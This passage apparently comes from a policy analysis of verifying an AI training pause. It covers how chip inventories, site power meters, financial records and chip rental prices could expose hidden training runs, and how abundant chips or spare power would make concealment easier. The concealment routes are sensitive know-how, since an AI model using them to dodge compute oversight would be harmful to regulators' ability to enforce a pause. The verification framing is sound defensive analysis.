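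If chips became plentiful, a closed inventory would still limit hidden training, because it includes every chip, used or idle. But inspectors could no longer treat an idle chip as suspicious, and owners would have less reason to notice a few missing. Meters at known sites would still work, although spare grid connections and unused turbines would make it easier to power a hidden site. Financial evidence would weaken most, since companies with canceled orders would have billions to spend on other things.

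The verifier could track whether other customers are using the chips freed by a pause by watching chip rental prices, which are public and change much faster than company accounts. A steady or rising price would suggest that customers were renting the freed chips. A sharp fall could mean that more chips were sitting idle, though it could also follow the release of a faster chip. Governments could respond by slowing chip production, or by requiring owners to declare idle clusters and let inspectors seal them.
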